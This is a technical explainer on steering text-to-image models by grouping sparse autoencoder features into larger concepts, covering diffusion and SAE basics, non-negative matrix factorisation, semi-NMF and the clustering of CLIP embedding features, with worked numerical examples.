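# Grouping sparse autoencoder features into higher-level concepts for steering generative image models

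## Image generators, sparse autoencoders and why single features are too small

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. As it runs, its layers compute long lists of numbers that determine much of what the picture will contain before any pixel exists. Since 2024 researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks, to break those numbers into thousands of separate features. Many features match something recognisable, such as a wooden surface, a pair of glasses or a tiger's stripes. Turning a feature up or down while the model runs changes the picture, which researchers call steering. But most features are smaller than the things people want to change in a picture, so several groups have looked for ways to bundle them into larger units, such as a dog or a lawn. Paint With Ember, an image editor that the interpretability company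 Goodfire released in 2025, uses such bundles.

### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise. During training, engineers take real images, add random noise to them in varying amounts, and train the network to predict the noise. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and arrive at a new image by removing a little at a time. Doing this on every pixel is expensive, and much of the effort goes into detail that nobody can see. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space. A first network shrinks each image to a much smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works only on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels in a single pass. The training objective of the denoising network is

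$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the compressed image with noise at level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, and $\tau(y)$ is the prompt $y$ after a text encoder has turned it into vectors. To generate an image, the program fills the grid with random numbers, runs the network, removes some of the estimated noise and runs the network again. Each round is one denoising step.

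The denoising network is usually a U-Net. Its first half makes the grid coarser layer by layer, a bottleneck follows, and the second half enlarges the grid to its original size. At the layer that matters most here, the grid is 16 × 16. Each of its 256 cells is called a patch, and in a 512 × 512 pixel picture a patch covers 32 × 32 pixels. The network represents each patch by a vector of 1,280 numbers, called the patch's activation at that layer.

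Patches would know nothing of each other or of the prompt without attention, an operation that mixes vectors according to how well they match:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In cross-attention, the queries $Q$ come from the patches, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt. A patch whose query matches the key of the word "dog" takes in more of that word's value. In self-attention, all three come from the patches, so information about the dog's head can reach the patches that will hold its body. As a result, the model will blend a local edit to the activations into its surroundings, but the effects may also spread to unedited patches.

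SDXL, a widely used latent diffusion model from Stability AI, has eleven transformer blocks in its U-Net that combine self-attention and cross-attention. Each block computes an update for every image patch and adds it to the patch's existing representation. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) switched off the update from down.2.1, a block in the first half of the network, and found that the size and orientation of objects and the framing of the whole scene changed. Goodfire chose the same block for its editor.

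### Why a fast model suits live editing

SDXL ordinarily takes about 50 denoising steps. SDXL Turbo, a descendant with the same architecture, takes one to four. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) introduced its training method, which was developed at Stability AI. Training starts from SDXL's weights and combines two objectives. The first is to fool a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The second is to match the denoised output of a frozen copy of SDXL. In a human preference test, SDXL Turbo with four steps beat SDXL with 50 steps in most comparisons, though its images were slightly less varied. Other few-step methods have followed, including SDXL-Lightning and NitroFusion (listed in the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, 2026), but *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) still singles out SDXL Turbo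 as a model that attracts interest for interactive use.

One-step generation is fast, which matters when a user drags an object across a canvas and wants to see the result at once. Each layer also runs only once, so an edit doesn't have to be scheduled over 50 steps. Sauer and colleagues showed that, for the same starting noise, the general layout stays the same at one, two and four steps, so the one-step image is a fair preview of the better image that more steps produce. Edits are also simpler in SDXL Turbo, where adding the edit is enough, because the model doesn't use classifier-free guidance. This common technique runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. Surkov and colleagues found that under guidance, an edit applied to both runs largely cancels out. Adding it only in the run with the prompt worked, but also subtracting it in the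 other run worked best.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The 1,280 numbers in an activation are hard to interpret one by one because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network represents more than 1,280 concepts, each as a direction in the 1,280-dimensional space. Such a space has room for far more than 1,280 nearly perpendicular directions, so the concepts can be told apart as long as only a few are present at a time.

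A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a long list of strengths $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Each position $i$ in the list is a feature. One SAE is used for all patches of a layer, so a feature's decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the same for every patch and image, while its strength $f_i$ varies from patch to patch. For SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues used a dictionary of 5,120 features, four times the length of the activation.

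In the older form of SAE, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises strengths, which pushes the SAE towards using few features. But it also penalises large strengths, so every active feature is weaker than it should be. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule from earlier work that keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Whoever trains the SAE can then choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produces it.

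TopK still keeps the same number of features for every activation, although a patch of empty sky needs fewer than a patch with an eye in it. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary. For a batch of $n$ activations, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths in the whole batch, so the average remains $k$. In their tests on language models, some activations used a single feature and others more than 80. Reconstruction improved over TopK at the same average sparsity. A trained SAE's results should not depend on what else is in the batch, so after training Bussmann and colleagues switched to a fixed threshold. They averaged the smallest positive strength kept in each of a number of batches, then set every strength below that average to zero. Paint With Ember uses an SAE of this type.

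Strengths in these SAEs are never negative, and the factorisation behind Paint With Ember depends on it. With ReLU this is plain. TopK alone would not guarantee it, since the tenth-largest number in a list can be below zero; Gao and colleagues therefore add a ReLU in their code, and report that it makes no visible difference to training because the largest strengths are almost always positive anyway. In BatchTopK the threshold is an average of positive numbers, so whatever exceeds it is positive too. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes the ReLU into the formula ahead of the selection. Hence a feature is either absent from a patch or present to some degree, and there is no such thing as minus three units of dog. (This holds for the strengths only. Activations and decoder directions contain negative numbers in abundance.)

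### Steering with a feature

To steer with feature $i$, one takes its decoder direction, scales it, and adds it to the activations of the chosen patches while the model is running:

$$x'_p = x_p + \alpha\, m_p\, d_i$$

Here $p$ indexes the patches, $m_p$ is 1 for patches inside the region and 0 outside, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. The decoder directions of Surkov and colleagues all have length one, so $\alpha$ is on the same scale as the feature strengths the SAE computes, and a value far above what the feature reaches in ordinary images is a warning sign. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations, without retraining. In one of their demonstrations, adding a tiger-texture feature to the region of a pirate's face produces a striped pirate.

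One could also attempt the same edit by encoding the activation, changing the feature strength $f_i$, decoding, and passing the result to the next layer. This isn't equivalent to steering the original activation $x$, because it replaces $x$ with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture. Since the decoder only adds up scaled directions, raising $f_i$ by $\alpha$ gives $\hat{x} + \alpha d_i$, whereas steering the original gives $x + \alpha d_i = \hat{x} + \alpha d_i + e$. Editing through the reconstruction therefore loses $e$ in every patch where it replaces the original activation, including patches the user didn't mean to change.

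How much an SAE's reconstruction error changes the image depends on the layer, and captured variance is a poor guide to it. Surkov and colleagues replaced the update of one block at a time with its SAE reconstruction and compared the resulting images with the originals. With 5,120 features and $k = 10$, the SAE for down.2.1 captured 73.7% of the variance in the activations, the most of the four blocks studied, yet its images changed the most. The average pixel changed by 65 on a scale from 0 to 765, compared with 40 for up.0.1, a late block concerned with colour and texture, where the SAE captured only 67.1% of the variance. This is probably because errors in down.2.1 disturb the composition, which later blocks build on. Surkov and colleagues describe the deviations as minor, but they chose to add and subtract directions on the original activations to keep reconstruction error from affecting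 their results.

Experiments on language models show more starkly how much an SAE can leave out. Gao and colleagues replaced an activation in GPT-4 with its reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The SAE preserved 98.2% of performance on a common scale where deleting the activation entirely counts as 0%. However, with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

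Keeping the original activation doesn't help someone who composes a new scene out of features, because the new scene has no original activation. Anything the dictionary cannot express will be missing from the scene.

### Why one feature is rarely one object

SAEs exhibit feature splitting, which means they spread what a person would regard as one concept over many narrower features. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), the article that accompanied Paint With Ember, gives the example of a cat's head, which no single feature in Goodfire's SAE covers. The article lists nine features that each cover some style or part, including cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around the face.

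This happens because SAEs are trained to minimise reconstruction error with a limited number of active features, and neither requirement favours features as broad as the concepts people have words for. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give each possible activation its own entry, reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, and reveal no structure. Real dictionaries are finite and stop well short of that, but training still pushes them toward narrower features.

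A related effect makes the general features that do exist less dependable. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "animal" and another for "cat". Every cat is an animal, so a patch of cat should switch on both. The SAE can instead use one feature by building the animal component into the direction for "cat" and leaving "animal" off whenever a cat is present. If the two original directions are perpendicular and of length one, two strengths of 1 become a single strength of about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41; under TopK, one of the $k$ places becomes free for another feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of SAEs in language models, calls this absorption and proves, for one such pair of features, that increasing absorption keeps lowering the sparsity penalty while reconstruction stays perfect. The proof covers an idealised case, and absorption may not be equally common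 in image models. Where it does occur, a user who picks the "animal" feature to select all the animals in a picture will miss those that have a feature of their own.

Training a smaller dictionary could force each feature to cover more, but reconstruction got worse when Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs with 640 features instead of 5,120. At down.2.1, again with $k = 10$, the captured variance fell from 73.7% to 62.8% and the reconstructed images differed more from the originals. There is also no reason to expect the smaller SAE's features to line up with objects, since it trains on the same objective.

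So the features stay small and numerous. On average, ten features are active in each of an image's 256 patches, which gives 2,560 non-zero strengths per image. Many of these belong to the same feature in neighbouring patches, but Goodfire still counts hundreds of different features in a typical image and says dozens would have to be combined into a single "dog" unit.

To move that dog to the left with the steering formula alone, the user would have to find every feature that contributes to it, subtract each one from the patches where the dog stands, and add it back farther left in the same spatial pattern and with the same relative strengths, since the muzzle and the tail draw on different mixtures of features. Features that belong to the grass would have to stay behind and fill the gap. If the user missed a few of the dog's features, part of the dog might remain where it was. Even a complete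 list of dog features would not be enough to select one dog among several. One of Goodfire's example images shows two golden retrievers in a rose garden, and a feature for golden fur would presumably be active on both. To select only the dog on the left, the unit has to specify where in the image its features are active as well as which features they are.

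## Non-negative matrix factorisation and its first use on network activations

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) produces units that each consist of a mixture of features and a map of how strongly that mixture appears in each patch. The method is much older than its use on image generators. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, traces it to a 1994 paper by Paatero and Tapper and credits a 1999 article by Lee and Seung with making it popular.

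### Splitting a table into factors

Suppose an SAE has processed one image. Its output is a table $V$ with a row for each patch and a column for each feature, and no entry is below zero. NMF approximates $V$ by the product of two smaller tables that also contain no negative entries:

$$V \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is the feature mixture of one factor, and the matching column of $W$ gives that factor's strength in every patch. The user picks the number of factors $r$, which is far smaller than the number of features. The usual aim is to make the squared error as small as possible:

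$$\min_{W \ge 0,\, H \ge 0} \lVert V - WH \rVert^2 = \sum_{p,i}\Big(V_{pi} - \sum_{k=1}^{r} W_{pk}H_{ki}\Big)^2$$

Take an image with only four patches and five features: fur, ear, muzzle, petal and leaf, in that order.

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4&2&2&0&0\\ 2&1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&3&1\\ 2&1&1&3&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\ 1&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&3&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

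The first factor represents a dog, with twice as much fur as ear or muzzle. The second represents a flower, with three units of petal to one of leaf. Patch 1 contains the dog at strength 2, patch 2 contains it at strength 1, and patch 3 contains only the flower. Patch 4 might lie where the dog's head overlaps a flowerbed. It contains both factors at strength 1, so its row in $V$ is (2,1,1,0,0) + (0,0,0,3,1) = (2,1,1,3,1). K-means clustering assigns each patch to a single group, so it could not divide this patch between dog and flower. With NMF, setting the dog's strength in patch 4 to zero removes fur, ear and muzzle together without changing the amounts of petal and leaf.

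NMF ignores which patches are neighbours, so shuffling the rows of $V$ shuffles the rows of $W$ in the same way and leaves $H$ unchanged. Two golden retrievers that activate the same features in the same proportions will therefore share one factor, whose map has two separate regions. To move only the dog on the left, the user has to select the left region of the map.

### Finding the factors

Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000), gave a simple procedure. It starts from positive numbers, usually random ones, and updates the two tables in turn:

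$$H_{ki} \leftarrow H_{ki}\,\frac{(W^{T}V)_{ki}}{(W^{T}WH)_{ki}} \qquad\qquad W_{pk} \leftarrow W_{pk}\,\frac{(VH^{T})_{pk}}{(WHH^{T})_{pk}}$$

Each update multiplies a non-negative number by a non-negative ratio, so the result is never negative. The ratio's numerator measures how much of a feature the data contain where the factor is active, and its denominator measures the same quantity in the current approximation.

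In the example, suppose $W$ has its correct values and every entry of $H$ starts at 1. For the fur entry of the first factor, the numerator adds up the fur in the four patches, weighted by the factor's strength in each: 2·4 + 1·2 + 0·0 + 1·2 = 12. The current guess has 2, 1, 1 and 2 units of fur in the patches, so the denominator is 2·2 + 1·1 + 0·1 + 1·2 = 7. The guess has too little fur, so the entry grows to 12/7, or 1.71. For petals, the numerator is 3 and the denominator is the same, so that entry shrinks to 3/7, or 0.43. After one update of $H$, the factors are (1.71, 0.86, 0.86, 0.43, 0.14) and (0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 2, 0.67), which already resemble a dog and a flower, and further updates bring them closer.

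Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error. They also claimed that repeating them leads to a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve. Gillis points out a gap in this claim. The updates multiply each entry, so an entry that reaches zero stays at zero even when a positive value would reduce the error. Programs can avoid this by keeping every entry slightly above zero, or by resetting a stuck entry to a small positive number.

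Even a true local optimum need not be the best solution overall. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the best approximation with two factors is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm can guarantee the best two-factor fit for every table in time that grows polynomially with the table's size. The problem is easy with one factor. Vandaele's result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that tables from real images are hard, and Gillis notes that the standard procedures have worked well in many applications. But running them doesn't prove that the resulting factors are the best.

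### Why the factors tend to be parts

If negative numbers are allowed, the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard and efficient method, gives the best approximation. For the dog and flower table, its two components are, up to scale, (2, 1, 1, 0.94, 0.31) and (−1.05, −0.52, −0.52, 3, 1). They reproduce the table exactly, as the NMF factors do, but the first is a dog with some flower mixed in, and the second is a flower minus some dog. Rebuilding patch 1, which contains no flower, requires adding 1.72 units of the first component and subtracting 0.54 units of the second so that the petals cancel.

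In NMF, one factor cannot cancel part of another. If a factor contains petals, every patch that uses it gets petals, so leaving petals out of a factor that many petal-free patches need reduces the error. Gillis illustrates the effect with 2,429 small grey photographs of faces, which NMF approximates with 49 basis images. Because the basis images can only be added, most of them show a local part that many faces share, such as eyes, a nose, a moustache or lips. The optimality conditions also help explain why $W$ and $H$ contain many zeros. At a local optimum, every entry either is zero or has a zero gradient, and an entry stops at zero if the error would keep falling as the entry went negative.

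This is only a tendency, and sometimes a weak one. Hyperspectral images are a close analogue of an SAE's output. Each pixel records brightness at 100 to 200 wavelengths, and the factors should be materials, so a pixel might be 30% grass and 70% road. Gillis reports that plain NMF usually does poorly on these images. Researchers therefore add terms to the objective that favour few materials per pixel or similar materials in neighbouring pixels. SAE strengths are already sparse, which should help, but non-negativity alone doesn't guarantee that a factor will match an object.

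### What the data leave undetermined

A factor's scale is arbitrary. Doubling the dog's mixture to (4,2,2,0,0) and halving its strengths to 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 leaves the product unchanged. We can compare a factor's strengths between patches, but "dog at 2" and "flower at 1" don't mean there is twice as much dog as flower. A program can fix the scale by convention, for instance by scaling every mixture to length one.

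Other ambiguities change what the factors mean. If we remove patch 3, the only patch with a flower and no dog, the original factors still fit the remaining three patches exactly. But the patches also fit exactly if the second factor is (2,1,1,3,1), a flower with a dog attached, and patch 4 consists of that factor alone. Mixtures of the two solutions work too. For any $t$ from 0 to 1, the second factor can be $(2t, t, t, 3, 1)$ if the dog's strength in patch 4 is $1 - t$. In a real image, if every patch with a saddle also contains horse, the error can be just as low with a "saddle on a horse" factor as with a "saddle" factor. Painting with the "saddle on a horse" factor would add horse wherever the user wanted a saddle.

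Gillis gives the general condition for a second solution. If $W, H$ is one solution and $Q$ is an invertible matrix, then $WQ$ and $Q^{-1}H$ form another solution with the same product, provided neither has negative entries. In the full four-patch example, the patches with only dog or only flower force $Q$ to be non-negative. Fur occurs only in the dog and petal only in the flower, which forces $Q^{-1}$ to be non-negative too. When both $Q$ and its inverse are non-negative, $Q$ can only rescale and reorder the factors. The two-factor solution is therefore otherwise unique, though few real images will have patches and features that separate this cleanly.

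The starting values also affect the result. If two factors start out identical, the multiplicative updates keep them identical. Different random starts can lead to different local optima, and *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) describes NMF as highly sensitive to its starting values. An editor could therefore divide the same image differently on a second run unless it always uses the same starting values.

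The user must also choose the number of factors. With one factor, the best fit to the example is the SVD's first component, (2, 1, 1, 0.94, 0.31). It leaves 30% of the table's squared size unexplained and rebuilds the pure flower patch as (0.90, 0.45, 0.45, 0.42, 0.14), with more fur than petal. With three factors the fit is perfect again, but the split is not unique. Fur can become a factor separate from ear and muzzle, or petal can separate from leaf. Gillis lists trial and error, the size of the SVD's successive components, and expert knowledge as the common ways to choose. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* instead uses sensitivity to starting points as a guide. It also warns that the factors may be unrelated to the known classes in the data, even when there are as many factors as classes.

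When the fit isn't exact, a residual $R = V - WH$ remains. For an activation $x_p$ that the SAE has already rebuilt with an error $e_p$, the full account is

$$x_p = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_k W_{pk}\, g_k + \sum_i R_{pi}\, d_i + e_p, \qquad g_k = \sum_i H_{ki}\, d_i$$

where $g_k$ is the direction in activation space that belongs to factor $k$. An image built from factors alone lacks both of the last two terms. The squared error also depends only on the feature strengths, not on what the features do to the picture. A feature that is weak and active in two patches costs little to drop, even if it is what makes an eye look like an eye.

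### Neuron groups in an image classifier

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, used NMF to make a neural network's internals easier to understand. They studied GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each of its layers runs a few hundred detectors, called channels, at every position of a grid. The output is a three-dimensional block of numbers, and Olah and colleagues call each detector at each position a neuron. They had already paired neurons with synthetic images that show what activates them, so a viewer could recognise a detector for floppy ears or for a dog's snout.

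That made individual neurons meaningful, but there were tens of thousands of them. Showing only the channels reduces the number to hundreds, still a lot to read, and hides where in the photograph each channel responded. Showing only the positions merges everything detected at each one. Olah and colleagues therefore argued that a useful interface must be "human scale" as well as meaningful. Many channels and positions are active together, so an overview can treat them as one unit, and it can omit the many others that are nearly inactive.

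To find such units, Olah and colleagues flattened the block into a table of positions by channels and applied NMF. GoogLeNet uses ReLU, so the table had no negative entries. A handful of neuron groups then summarised a layer, each with its own map over the photograph. They could also estimate a group's influence on an output such as "Labrador retriever" by taking the dot product of the group's activations with the gradient of that output. This is a linear estimate, and they didn't switch groups off to check it. In their experience, the groups were more independent and more meaningful than those from factorisations that allow negative numbers, but they give no measurements.

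Olah and colleagues computed a new set of groups for each photograph because they considered it ineffective to reuse a set on another. They acknowledged that factorisation loses information and pointed out that the choice of table to factorise determines what is lost. Factorising the activations preserves what the network detected. Factorising the gradients would prioritise what could change its output, and factorising the attributions, which combine activations and gradients, would prioritise what caused the output it gave. A factorisation that took into account each feature's effect on the picture could therefore keep the forgotten eye.

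Olah and colleagues picked GoogLeNet because its neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Even so, some of them respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and any group that includes such a neuron also mixes those things. Goodfire says the article inspired its own method, which applies NMF to SAE features instead of neurons.

### Factorising activations without an SAE

An SAE takes a lot of training and leaves part of every activation unexplained. Plain NMF needs an SAE or something similar, because the activations of SDXL Turbo contain negative numbers. A relaxed version, semi-NMF, requires only the strengths in $W$ to be non-negative and allows any sign in $H$, so it can factorise the 256 × 1,280 table of an image's activations directly. Each factor is then already a direction that one can add to the activations. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*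 (2024) uses semi-NMF because it accepts negative activations, and adds a penalty so that few concepts are active in each sample.

If factors can have negative entries, they can cancel each other, which makes them less like parts. In the four-patch example, semi-NMF also allows an exact fit using the factors (2, 1, 1, −3, −1) and (0, 0, 0, 3, 1), with strengths (2,2), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,2). The first factor is now a dog minus a flower, and patch 1 is represented as containing two units of flower that the first factor cancels. Plain NMF rules out this solution, but semi-NMF needs further constraints, such as sparsity, to discourage it.

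The most detailed comparison with SAEs comes from work on language models. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to the neurons of MLP layers, which process each word or word fragment separately. They used 200 sentences about 20 concepts, written by GPT-4o-mini. In the main experiments they extracted 100 factors per layer from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and kept only the largest 1% of each factor's entries to make it sparse. They compared these factors with 100 features per layer drawn at random from large public SAEs, and with the features of small 100-feature SAEs that they trained on the same sentences.

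One test checked whether each factor responds to the concept it seems to represent. GPT-4o-mini described each factor from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. More than three quarters of the factors responded more strongly to the sentences that fit. Semi-NMF did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it did better than the small SAEs.

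To test steering, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the words "I think that", added or subtracted a factor at seven strengths, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the continuations from 0 to 2, separately for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. They kept the best result for each factor. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE at every layer they tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept.

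Semi-NMF's lead is real, but the steering was weak in absolute terms. In Llama, the average combined score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in the best one, out of a maximum of 2. The comparison may also favour semi-NMF, because its factors came from sentences about a few clear concepts, while the public SAEs had to cover language in general, and a random sample of their features will include obscure ones. The small SAEs were trained on the same sentences, but Shafran and colleagues found them hard to train on so little data. Their features were active too often when sparsity was weak, and many were never active when it was strong. All the semi-NMF runs used 500 factors or fewer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise describes semi-NMF as competitive at small scale and systematic comparisons at large scale as still limited.

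Shafran and colleagues also tested different starting points. Random, SVD and k-means starts gave similar scores, though k-means starts needed about 1,500 updates on average and random starts about 3,300. The three may still have found different factors, and a user would see any change in the factors from one run to the next.

In another experiment they factorised the factors repeatedly, with fewer each time, and narrow concepts merged into broader ones. In GPT-2 Small, factors for single weekdays combined into factors for parts of the week and then for days in general. In GPT-2 Large, they tested whether such a hierarchy affects the model's output by amplifying the neurons that all seven weekday factors share. This raised the scores of all seven day names. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised the score of that day's name and lowered most of the others. So factorisation can group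 concepts at several levels without an SAE, at least in language models.

For image editing, the SAE still has a practical advantage. A semi-NMF factor is a list of 1,280 positive and negative numbers, most of which mean nothing on their own. It could steer an image, but a user who wanted the same dog with longer fur would have no obvious number to adjust. With a factor made of SAE features, the user can see which features it contains. The dictionary is also the same for every image, so "fur" in one image's factor is the same feature as "fur" in another's.

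## Clustering the features of a CLIP image embedding

In *Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the year before Goodfire released Paint With Ember, Daujotas (2024) clustered SAE features into units for steering image generators. The SAE takes as input the output of CLIP, a separate network that supplies many generators with a description of the picture to draw, rather than the generator's own activations. CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture instead of one per patch, so the method is easy to apply to an existing generator but offers no control over where things appear in the picture.

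### What CLIP passes to a generator

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with accompanying text, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, called an embedding. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training lowers

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/T)}$$

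where $u_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ that of its text, both scaled to length one, and $T$ is a learned constant. The loss falls when an image's embedding lies close to its own text and far from the other texts in the batch. A second term does the same with images and texts swapped.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a diffusion model trained to run CLIP's image encoder in reverse. In the full system, unCLIP, a network called the prior turns a caption into a CLIP image embedding, and the diffusion model, called the decoder, generates an image from that embedding. Editing the embedding before it reaches the decoder changes the image, and the decoder needs no retraining because an edited embedding is the same kind of input.

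The open-source generator Kandinsky 2.2 has the same division (ai-forever, *Kandinsky 2.2*, code repository). Its model card shows how to mix the embeddings of the text "a cat", a picture of a cat and a picture of a starry night, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 (Kandinsky Community, *Kandinsky 2.2*). Stable Cascade can also generate variations of an existing image from its CLIP embedding (Stability AI, *Introducing Stable Cascade*).

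Ramesh and colleagues generated variations from a single embedding that had the same subject and style but differed in shape and orientation, so the embedding does not specify much of the layout. It still contains more information than the best-matching caption. One of their tests used an image of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod". CLIP assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and the apple's variety 0.02%, yet the decoder usually generated apples from the embedding and never generated an iPod.

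Ramesh and colleagues also edited images using text. They subtracted the embedding of "a photo of a landscape in winter" from that of "a photo of a landscape in fall", then moved the image's embedding in the resulting direction. This method only works for changes that people can describe in words. Daujotas used an SAE to look for controls for visual qualities that are hard to name.

### Two sparse autoencoders for CLIP

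Daujotas had already published one such SAE in June 2024, in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, and trained a new one for the August case study. Both work on embeddings of 1,280 numbers. (SDXL Turbo's down.2.1 block happens to use vectors of the same length, but the two spaces have nothing to do with each other.)

| | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.4 million from ImageNet | 5 million from LAION-2B |
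| Features in the dictionary | 163,840 (128 × 1,280) | 81,920 (64 × 1,280) |
| Features that are ever active | about 58,000 | 60,620 |
| Average active features per image | not given | about 60 |
| Variance captured | 88% | 65% |

Daujotas attributes the drop in captured variance to the training images, since LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, is more varied than ImageNet. That is plausible but hard to check. The second dictionary is half the size, and captured variance depends heavily on how many features may be active at once. Commenters on the June post made this objection and asked for the number. (The case study also names ViT-g-14 as the CLIP encoder, whereas Kandinsky 2.2 and the June post use ViT-bigG-14. This is probably a slip, because directions learned from one encoder would mean nothing to a decoder built for another.)

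About 60 features are active in a typical image, and several often seem to represent the same thing, such as cats or a pattern. Daujotas found that each captured a different nuance of the subject. Sparser SAEs used fewer, more generic features for each subject but reconstructed the embedding less well. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. To keep the detail, Daujotas kept the more specific features and looked for a way to handle several together.

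A single feature can still be enough for a rough edit. In the June experiments, raising one feature far above its usual strength changed the picture even when many similar features were active. Grouping matters more when the user wants to keep the same cat in the photograph but make it more or less prominent.

### From sixty features to a few groups

The method groups the features of one image at a time. It encodes the image and lists its active features, each with a strength $f_j$ and a decoder direction $d_j$. It then scales every direction to length one, giving $u_j = d_j/\lVert d_j\rVert$, and runs spherical k-means, which clusters the directions by the angles between them.

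The user or program first chooses a number of groups $k$ and $k$ starting directions, called centres. K-means assigns each feature to the centre at the smallest angle from it. It then moves each centre to the average direction of its features, giving stronger features more weight, and repeats these two steps until no feature changes group. Like NMF, k-means can produce different results from different starting points.

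A busy street needs more groups than a plain portrait, so Daujotas didn't fix $k$. The program tries a range of values and adds up the strengths in each group, a total called its activation mass. It keeps the largest $k$ for which every group reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$k=\max\Big\{k' : \min_{i\le k'}\sum_{j\in C_i} f_j\ \ge\ \tau\Big\}$$

Here $C_1,\dots,C_{k'}$ are the groups from a k-means run with $k'$ clusters. Daujotas found thresholds of 20 and 5 most useful and expected other SAEs to need different values. The higher threshold gives fewer, larger groups. If an image's strengths add up to 100, it can have at most five groups at $\tau = 20$ and at most 20 at $\tau = 5$.

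Suppose a photograph of a tabby cat on a misty lawn has six active features, and that their directions lie in a plane, so a single angle describes each one. The features are cat face (10°, strength 12), tabby fur (20°, 9), whiskers (25°, 3), grass (80°, 10), meadow (90°, 6) and fog (150°, 6). The best groupings are:

| $k$ | Groups | Smallest activation mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six features | 46 |
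| 2 | face, fur, whiskers / grass, meadow, fog | 22 |
| 3 | face, fur, whiskers / grass, meadow / fog | 6 |
| 4 | face / fur, whiskers / grass, meadow / fog | 6 |
| 5 | face / fur, whiskers / grass / meadow / fog | 6 |
| 6 | every feature alone | 3 |

At $\tau = 20$ the rule produces two groups, with the fog and the lawn together in one. At $\tau = 5$ it produces five, separating the cat's face from its fur. Most people would choose three groups, for the cat, the lawn and the fog, but no threshold produces them. The rule keeps splitting groups as long as the pieces are heavy enough, however similar they are, so it can divide a single concept just because that concept is strong.

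Daujotas uses activation mass because it seemed to track importance. Lowering a fog feature thinned the fog, and lowering the features for an animal shrank the animal until it disappeared. But many of the top-activating features in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* represented image borders, compression artefacts and tiny differences in light, so a group can pass the threshold even if it contains nothing a user would want to edit.

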